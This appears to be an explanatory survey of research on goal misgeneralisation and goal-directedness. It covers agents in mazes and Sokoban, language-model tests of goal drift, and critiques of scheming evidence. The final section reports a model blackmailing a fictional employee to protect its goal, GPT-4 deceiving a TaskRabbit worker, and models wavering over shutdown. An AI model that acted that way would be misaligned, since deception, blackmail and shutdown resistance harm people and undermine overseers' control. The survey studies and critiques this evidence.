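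The definitions work best when it is easy to separate a system's goal from its skills. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an assistant books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight using a weighted sum of the cost, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night. Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3. In the assistant's training examples, she always chose a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop, and the weights 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices just as well.

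Suppose the assistant learned the second set of weights and must choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 5 and a night flight that costs 9. By Alice's weights, the day flight scores −5 and the night flight scores −9 − 3 = −12. By the learned weights, they score 5 and 9 + 2 = 11, so the assistant books the night flight. It clearly has the skill to book the day flight, since changing two weights would be enough to make it do so.

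A neural network has no such list of numbers to edit. Researchers have to tune it and see what happens, and tuning can change skills and goals together. If 50 practice runs in building B teach the corner robot to fetch the parcel from its shelf, it probably had most of the skills already, and the practice changed its goal. But 50 runs might also teach the robot at the door to turn a round knob. It would then also count as capable, although intuitively it had lacked a skill, not a goal. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and they don't define "quickly".

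Langosco and colleagues use a different formal definition, based on Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agent and device explanations. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and agent explanations fit its behaviour better than device explanations on average. This definition has no condition about skills, so the two definitions can classify the parcel robot differently.

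| What the robot does in building B | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brings the parcel to the desk | No failure | No failure |
| Goes to the empty corner every time | Goal misgeneralisation | Goal misgeneralisation, if a little tuning would get it to fetch the parcel |
| Heads for the parcel but can't open the door | Goal misgeneralisation, because it earns no reward but still looks like an agent | Capability generalisation failure, unless a little tuning would teach it to open the door |
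| Wanders | Capability failure, because it doesn't look like an agent | Capability generalisation failure if a little tuning doesn't help, and neither kind of failure if it does |

The first verdict on the robot at the door seems wrong. Langosco and colleagues presumably wouldn't accept it, because they also describe goal misgeneralisation informally as appearing to optimise a different reward. But applying that description requires already knowing that the robot is after the parcel.

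The formula was tested on paths through a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that there was an agent when the path led to the goal or to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when the path started somewhere unfamiliar and moved at random. These paths were constructed to represent clear cases, so the test doesn't show how well the formula would classify the behaviour of trained agents.

### Whether the agent ever had the intended goal

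The blog post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* argues that the word "misgeneralisation" is often misleading, because it suggests that an agent learned the right goal and then extended it wrongly. Its example is primates who became clever enough to invent condoms. They had desires that happened to lead to offspring in the environment where they evolved, but they had never really had a concept of reproductive fitness to misapply.

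The post contrasts two AI systems that both make people happy in training. One has a slightly wrong concept of happiness and, once powerful enough, locks people up and drugs them. The other has a mixture of goals, such as getting energy and memory, that happened to balance out in a way that made people happy. Correcting its concept of happiness would not help, because it was never pursuing happiness.

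One reader replied that "generalisation" just means that a system is trained in some situations and acts in others. On this view, "mis" only means that the result isn't what the programmers intended, as when a programmer says her software did the wrong thing. Another reader argued that the goal that misgeneralises is one observers attribute to the system to model its behaviour, whatever its "innate" goal may be.

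These replies correctly describe how Shah and colleagues use the term, but the objection still limits what one may infer. By their definitions, the corner robot's behaviour in building A was consistent with the goal of fetching parcels. This does not show that anything in the robot was ever directed at parcels, or that the robot lost something when it moved to building B, though a history-based account might still attribute that goal to it.

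### Inside a network that solves mazes

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the goals inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network moves a mouse through a maze to reach cheese, which during training was always within the five-by-five squares in the top right corner. The network sees a picture of the whole maze, so it never has to search for the cheese.

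When the cheese was elsewhere, the same network steered the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,200 mazes with a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances, including how far the cheese was from the decision square, was right 82.4% of the time. For a path of a given length, the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line.

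They conclude that the network pursues several goals and that features of the maze determine which. It could also be following a single rule, such as "head for the top right unless there is cheese nearby". Behaviour alone doesn't favour either description, which is partly why they looked inside the network.

About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of numbers, called channels, laid out roughly like a map of the maze. In 11 of these, the high numbers moved when the cheese moved. The researchers then changed the network's activity at this point in several ways, without retraining it.

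| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Replaced the 11 channels with those from a maze with the cheese in another place | The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes |
| Set a single number in one channel to a high value | The mouse often went towards the corresponding place, but sometimes ignored it |
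| Subtracted the difference that cheese makes to the activity | The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese |
| Added that difference instead | No effect on how likely it was to go for the cheese |
| Added the difference made by moving the top right-hand end of the maze higher up | The mouse became more likely to go to the corner |
| Subtracted that difference instead | It did not become less likely to go to the corner |

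The decision-square tests used mazes with the cheese outside its training region, so these interventions worked in conditions that did not occur in training. But they gave only partial control. Mini and colleagues measured this by removing the cheese and calculating the average probability that the mouse would take each correct step towards a square they had chosen. The probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, the chance of taking ten correct steps in a row is about 1%. Control was better for squares near the route to the top right. Moving real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

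This is close to the test in which the engineer replaces the parcel robot's stored description with that of an umbrella. Changing the 11 channels can change where the mouse goes, so they do more than register where the cheese is. They also suggest another possible explanation of why the robot goes to the empty corner. It might contain a mechanism directed at parcels, but have a stronger tendency to go to the corner unless the parcel is close by. The company could test this in building B by gradually moving the parcel closer to the robot's route.

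### Plans in a network trained without a model

The maze network shows that a system can have more than one goal-like tendency, but it provides little evidence about planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character must push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The network learned by a model-free method, without a built-in model of the game or a built-in procedure for searching through possible moves.

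Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity at each square, the direction from which the character would next step onto it and the direction in which the character would next push a box off it. The classifiers did far better with the network's activity than with the picture of the board. Their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes appeared before the character moved, and the network sometimes replaced an unworkable route with a longer one that worked. The planned routes improved when the researchers made the character wait five steps at the start.

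To test whether the plans affected what the network did, researchers designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then changed the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never use and the first step of the long route as one it would take.

An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. In the last of the network's three layers, interventions concerning the character's own path succeeded in 98.8% of attempts, and those concerning a box's path succeeded in 80.6%. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. In the first layer, interventions concerning a box's path succeeded in only 56.2% of attempts.

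These 400 levels were outside the training set, but they were rotations and reflections of 50 designs and followed the normal rules. Bush and colleagues also show examples of the network planning in stranger conditions, with extra boxes and targets, or with walls that appear and disappear. These are individual examples, so we can't infer from them how often the network succeeds in such conditions.

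*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a network of this kind builds its plans. Some of its channels store the direction in which it will push a box from each square. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a box's position, so they amount to part of a learned model of the game. These connections extend plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values, which travel back along the plan and delete its last few steps so that an alternative can replace them.

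These results complicate the link between model-free learning and habit. Butlin's condition for acting for reasons requires a system to search forward with a model. The Sokoban networks seem to come close to meeting it even though nobody designed them to, so how an agent learned is a poor guide to how it chooses its actions.

However, Bush and colleagues changed only the network's route. It still put the boxes on the targets, so their experiment is evidence that the network can reach the same outcome in different ways. It doesn't show whether the network's goal was the targets themselves or some feature that always accompanied them in training. Testing that would require separating the two, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.

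### One fixed goal or many local ones

The maze network and the Sokoban networks bear on a dispute about what more capable systems will be like. Some alignment writers expect them to become "wrapper-minds", in which a single fixed goal directs everything the system does. According to shard theory, training instead produces many smaller tendencies, or "shards", each strengthened by past rewards and activated by certain situations.

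Defenders of wrapper-minds ask how an agent could win a game it had never seen. It would have to work out how the game functions and then set itself a suitable goal, such as shooting the other team. An agent that had only played familiar games could have memorised a goal for each one. But if it also reliably finds the right goal in unfamiliar games, they argue, whatever produces its goals must contain some general representation of winning.

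Shard theorists reply that the agent may just be recognising cues. It sees armed players in red and blue, which resembles games where shooting the other colour led to reward, so it tries that. This does not require an overall goal of winning, and it would fail if winning this game required standing still for 30 seconds. Both this agent and one with a single fixed goal would have to discover such a rule by trying things out.

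The last point seems right, so success across many games doesn't show which of the two views is correct. A better test would give the agent information that matters only to the overall goal. Animals eat, rest and look after their young, all of which tends to increase the number of their descendants. Suppose an animal learned it could clone itself. This would be very important to an animal with the goal of leaving descendants, but one that only wanted food, rest and living young would carry on as before. Until then, both kinds of animal would have behaved much the same, however many environments they had lived in.

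Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* also distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system has one part that specifies the goal and another that works out how to achieve it, like the flight assistant with its three weights. In a messy system, values, beliefs, habits of attention and skills are so mixed together that they are hard to tell apart. Carlsmith associates messiness with "sphex-ish" behaviour, which looks goal-directed but depends on rules that stop serving the apparent goal when conditions change slightly. He thinks messiness is a matter of degree and that people are somewhere in the middle.

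Carlsmith gives the example of a trader who has learned good rules of thumb for the bond market. She may do better there than someone who reasons explicitly about every trade, even though her rules would lead to bad trades in cryptocurrencies. He thinks that pressure to cope with varied environments favours explicit reasoning, while pressure to be quick and efficient in a limited range of environments favours rules of thumb. So training can make a system better at its task without making it more flexible.

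Her failure in the new market would not show that she didn't want to make money. If she noticed her losses and changed her methods, that would be good evidence that she wanted to make money but had lacked a skill. If she kept applying the bond rules despite repeated losses, it would be more natural to say that the rules, not the goal, were controlling her trades. A frozen policy without memory or a learned method of adapting can't learn from its losses, so it would keep failing whether or not it had been pursuing the goal in training.

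Shah and colleagues' question of whether a system lacks a skill or a goal may have no clear answer if the system is messy. Carlsmith imagines two people of similar ability working on a factory farm. One loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities, while the other enjoys the work. The first will probably do the job less well, however hard he tries, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. It would be hard to say whether he lacks a skill or has a competing goal.

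The maze network fits shard theory fairly well, since nearby cheese activates a tendency that distant cheese often doesn't. In the recent *EVOKE* tests, agents often chose the action that suited a different goal in the same situation, which also suggests that their behaviour is tied to particular situations. The Sokoban networks look more like unified systems, with a search procedure that works on many layouts.

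We can infer little from these results about a system trained on thousands of different tasks. Mini and colleagues trained their network only on mazes with cheese in one corner, so a general goal would have helped it little in training. If Carlsmith is right about varied environments, broader training should make a system less dependent on local rules, and the effect of randomising the coin's position in just 2% of levels is consistent with this. But broader training could also lead a system to learn more local rules, and testing it in another environment that resembles its training might not show which had happened.

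### What a change of surroundings can show

Changing the environment is a good way to rule out particular goals. Moving the coin counted against the coin being the agent's goal, and the permeable wall counted against the wall being its goal. But each experiment tested a goal the researchers had already thought of, and could distinguish that goal only from other goals that would produce different behaviour in the new setting.

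Changing an agent's surroundings is less good at showing that a goal is absent. Anyone who saw the mouse only in the mazes where it went to the corner would have concluded that it had no interest in cheese, but its network contained a mechanism that could send it to cheese under other conditions. The company would have to vary the conditions much more widely or examine the parcel robot's internal workings to rule out a similar mechanism.

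These experiments also don't show how common such failures are. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation. They would like to know what share of the features that stay fixed during training cause problems when they later change.

Many features of an agent's surroundings always stay the same throughout training, and developers may not notice them until they change. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. It always booked restaurants, because she liked to meet her friends there. Its developers could have tested it with new friends, restaurants and cities without finding out whether it aimed to book restaurants or to arrange meetings wherever she preferred.

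## Tests of language models, from behaviour and from internal activity

A language model can learn a goal in training, as the agents that learned to run to the end of a level did, or be given one in its prompt, the text it receives before it acts. Transfer means something different for each kind of goal.

Suppose the company uses a language model to control the parcel robot and tells it to "fetch the parcel". This goal transfers if the robot keeps pursuing the parcel when a corridor closes, when the job takes all day, or when someone in the lift suggests that plants matter more than parcels. But if the company changes the instruction to "fetch the umbrella", the robot should stop pursuing the parcel. A goal instilled by training should persist when the instruction changes. If training has given the model the goal of not hurting anyone, it should avoid running into people whatever it is fetching.

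One could also describe the model as having a single trained goal, to do what its prompt asks, and treat the parcel and umbrella tasks as ways of pursuing it. On that description, a robot that abandons the parcel partway through has also failed to transfer a trained goal. Experimenters often state the goal in the prompt so that they know what the model is supposed to pursue, but trained goals that conflict with it can still affect the results.

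### Skills that a model has but does not use

A model that does badly at a task may lack the necessary skill, or may have it and not use it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish these cases. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, so a weak model that makes full use of its capabilities can score as highly as a strong one.

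Their tasks take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. The researchers also test the relevant skill separately, by asking the model only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate what it would build if it estimated every block that well and stacked the two that seemed tallest. The score is

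GD = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result).

To take some invented numbers, suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 7 cm high. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 16 cm on average. In one run of the simulation, the errors drawn from the model's record might be −0.3, −0.6 and +0.5 cm, which gives estimates of 8.7, 7.4 and 7.5 cm. The simulated model would then stack the 9 cm and 7 cm blocks and get 16 cm instead of 17. Everitt and colleagues repeat this 10,000 times. If the simulated tower is 17 cm high in 95% of runs and 16 cm in the rest, the predicted result is 16.95. If the real model builds the 17 cm tower in only 76% of its attempts at the whole task, and otherwise the 16 cm one, its actual result is 16.76. So

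GD = (16.76 − 16) / (16.95 − 16) = 0.8.

A clumsier model that managed only 76% in the simulation as well would score 1, although its towers would be no taller.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025.

| Task | What the model had to do | How fully models used their skills |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | No model clearly reached a full score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. |
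| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two nearly equal towers, on paper | Several models reached a full score. |
| Plan and execute | Divide the blocks and build the towers, despite random disruptions and distracting text | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower, because they built almost perfectly when building was the whole task but no better than the others here. |
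| Combined | Measure, divide and build | No model clearly reached a full score. The same two came closest. |

Much of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something afterwards than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they faced the whole task at once, so the length of the text they had to handle doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also helped, but its results were still well below what its skills predicted.

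The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. That order also roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling, though the order of the Gemini models differed. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and depends only partly on the task.

This is a kind of transfer, but it concerns how fully a model used its skills, not any particular goal. A model could score 1 on every task and still have no goal that lasted beyond the prompt. All the tasks also involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues would like hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before anyone treats the measure as well established.

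A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model pursues goals weakly in general, either. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues compare this to animals, which always trade off pursuing their goals against saving energy. The researchers also tried some models that reason at length before answering, but left them out because they often made up the environment's replies. We can therefore infer little from the study's scores about the reasoning models released since.

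### A language model in a maze

Separate tests of skill still do not show whether a model failed because it had a wrong picture of its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore examined a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They cite Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about behavioural measures as one reason for this approach.

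The study tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose published weights let anyone examine its internal workings. The model received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, and chose one step at a time. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, from fully open to a maze without loops. There were ten grids for each combination of size and density, and the model attempted each grid ten times. The share of its steps that were the best available fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

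The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. So the model wasn't following a rule such as "head for the top right", which would have failed on many of the original grids too.

However, this comparison could miss a milder bias. Suppose the model took the best step 95% of the time when the goal was to its right and 75% of the time when it was to its left, and that half the original grids had the goal on each side. Reflecting every grid would swap the two halves and leave the average at 85%. Comparing each grid with its mirror image would show as many gains as losses. Whether the actual test had this problem depends on how evenly the goals were split between left and right. Sorting the results by the direction of the goal would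 be one way to check.

Another change, hiding each square until the model came within sight of it, had a much larger effect. The model turned back needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a far more capable model, had most of the same problems, although it didn't walk into walls. Arghal and colleagues left these grids out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the skill or the goal. Like the robot at the round doorknob, the models may have had the goal but lacked the skill.

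Arghal and colleagues also added keys to some of the grids. When the model needed a key to open a locked door in its way, it reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps were towards the key. Langosco and colleagues' agent similarly kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use, but it did so much more often. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it included a fairly long explanation of how to use keys and doors.

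In a third kind of grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With about 100 runs of each kind, that difference of about four runs could easily be chance. The preference for the route with the key is better evidence that the key influenced the model. But a preference between two equally good routes doesn't count against the model's having the goal, since any agent has to take one of them.

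### Maps and plans inside the model

Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers, or probes, on the model's internal activity to find out what information it had about the grid. Using activity from just before the model began to reason about its next step, one probe correctly identified about 70 to 75% of squares as wall, open space, agent or goal. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted signals, identified at most 39% correctly. The better probe often labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guesses at the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares out on average, even on the largest grids.

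An agent with the right goal can still make the wrong move because of a false belief, so the researchers worked out the best step on each decoded map and compared it with what the model did.

| Density of walls | Steps that were best on the real grid | Steps that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes on the real grid that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100% | 94.6% | no mistakes |
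| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

In their summary for the conference, Arghal and colleagues suggest that imperfect beliefs explain many of the apparent failures better than a lack of goal-directedness. The right-hand column gives this some support, especially where there are few walls. But some of the matches will be due to chance, because two of the four possible steps are often equally good on an open grid. It would help to know how often a deliberately wrong map would fit the mistakes.

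The real grid also predicted the model's steps better than the decoded map did at five of the six densities, and most of the steps that looked wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. So the probe must often have decoded locations incorrectly when the model had them right, and we can't simply treat the decoded map as what the model believed.

The researchers also trained decoders to predict the model's next ten steps all at once from its activity. The best decoder predicted the next step correctly in 41.5% of cases before the model reasoned and in 66.5% after. It predicted the first five steps correctly in 7.3% of cases before the reasoning and less often after it. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's activity away from the overall layout and longer plans and towards the next step.

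Random guessing would get one step right 25% of the time and five in a row about 0.1% of the time, so the activity seems to contain some information about later steps. But routes often continue in a straight line, so a decoder that had only learned to predict more steps in the same direction would also beat random guessing.

A decoded plan can still add to the evidence from behaviour. If a decoder can recover a route before the model takes it, the model is probably not just reacting to one square at a time. This doesn't show that the model uses the decoded information, because a decoder can also find information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

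Arghal and colleagues tested this by copying in activity from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. If that activity guided the model, its next step should have suited the other grid. When they changed one layer at a time, the model's step didn't change in any of 456 attempts. When they changed all the layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered, the step always changed. But changing every layer where the model reads the grid is much like showing it another grid, so that result doesn't show that the decoded map guides the model. In the Sokoban networks, by contrast, changing the decoded plan usually changed the route.

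The negative result doesn't show that the model doesn't use the map, since the relevant information may be spread across many layers. Even if the model does use the map, it could use the same map for a different goal. The prompt marked the goal with a letter, so a useful control would be to tell the model to avoid that letter and see whether the map stays the same while the decoded plan changes.

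### Keeping a goal through a long task

GPT-OSS-20B received its instructions again at every step, so it never had to keep its goal for long without a reminder. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested models for "goal drift", a gradual departure from the original goal, over a long task in which other people argue for a different goal.

Each model played a portfolio manager at a fictional company. The standing instructions in its system prompt told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news and emails that favoured the other goal but did not directly tell it to change. The main drift score is the share of its budget that the model invested in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. If those shares were 80% and 60%, the score would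 be 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the model that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case.

Trained goals may explain part of this. The messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models in the study, drifted furthest from profit, with scores above 0.9. The models may have remembered the goal in their prompt but acted on a trained goal that transferred to this setting. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the difference between the two goals came from the models' own preferences or from differences between the messages.

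In a harder test, the prompt told the model to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, which began with up to 64 steps of profit-seeking, though it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

Arike and colleagues suspect that models drift because they copy patterns from earlier text. A long stretch of meaningless text between the instructions and the decision mostly caused much less drift than a stretch of profit-seeking did. But when the researchers replaced the model's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of replies replaced. They consider this only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

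Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the stock-trading test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a strongly worded prompt, all of them showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Several continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. All the takeovers started from the same transcript, so a different transcript might have had a different effect.

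Menon and colleagues also tested for the opposite problem, keeping a goal for too long. A model pursued profits for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote its system prompt to make emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, but Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing profits. Qwen3-235B had abandoned the same goal when it took over from GPT-4o mini. In both cases it did what the earlier part of the transcript did, which suggests that its persistence had more to do with imitation than with an especially robust goal of making money, though one could not tell this from its investments in this test alone.

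A model's statements about its goal are not a reliable guide either. When Arike and colleagues asked models to state their goal at the end of a run, those that had drifted further were more likely to state the wrong one. In the later study, however, many models identified the right goal after taking over and invested new money accordingly, but still failed to sell the stocks they had inherited. Misunderstanding may explain some of these failures. When the prompt spelled out that the budget included stocks already held, GPT-5 mini went from following its goal imperfectly to following it consistently, while most other models improved slightly or not at all.

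Models that did well in one test also did not always do well in another. Qwen3-235B was among the models most prone to drift, but only the two GPT-5 models were better at following the system prompt when a user directly contradicted it. Most models recovered from a bad start much better in a simulated emergency room than in stock trading. In the emergency room, the prompt told them to put insured patients first, and they came under pressure to put the sickest first instead.

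Goldstein and Levinstein, who found the evidence about models' desires inconclusive, wanted to know how much behaviour varies with the prompt. In these experiments it varied a great deal for some models and very little for GPT-5.1, so a general conclusion about language models would be misleading. The experiments also provide more evidence about goals set by a prompt than about preferences a model might have without one. Testing for such preferences would require offering the same choice in many wordings and checking whether the model kept choosing the same outcome.

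### Striking episodes

Some of the best-known claims about models' goals come from single episodes or a few contrived scenarios. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise the evidence of this kind available in mid-2025. They focus mainly on "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want it to have.

They compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words. But the researchers didn't work out how often apt combinations would turn up by chance. Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longer "sentences"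 were mostly repeated requests for things like oranges.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in research on scheming. For example, people often cite a report that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out machines. They rarely add that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. In another study, models told to give wrong answers gave more of them, which could simply mean that they follow instructions.

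They also propose a control for experiments that give a model conflicting instructions, such as to finish its task at all costs and to let someone shut it down. An experimenter could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers as much over desserts as over shutdown, its wavering over shutdown is poor evidence that it wants to survive.

Summerfield and colleagues are asking for evidence that a model's goals transfer across contexts. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being disposed to violence offstage. In one well-known experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee to protect its goal, but the researchers had designed the story to rule out other ways of achieving it. Before attributing a goal to the model, one would want to know whether it still pursued the same end when the story changed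 and harmless means were available. Arghal and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this critique, agree that the evidence for scheming is limited and often anecdotal, and present their own study as a first step towards better evidence.

One objection is that a single episode may be enough if we are worried about the worst case. A model that blackmails someone in only one of every 10,000 runs would still do so 100 times in a million runs. Summerfield and colleagues answer that we need to know whether the behaviour recurs. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out might be cheating or might have made a mistake, and we can't tell which from a single call. They seem right about what it takes to attribute a goal, but the risk of rare harm is still a good reason for precautions. An employee has much the same reason to object to a blackmail threat whether the model has a lasting goal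 or is only playing a part.
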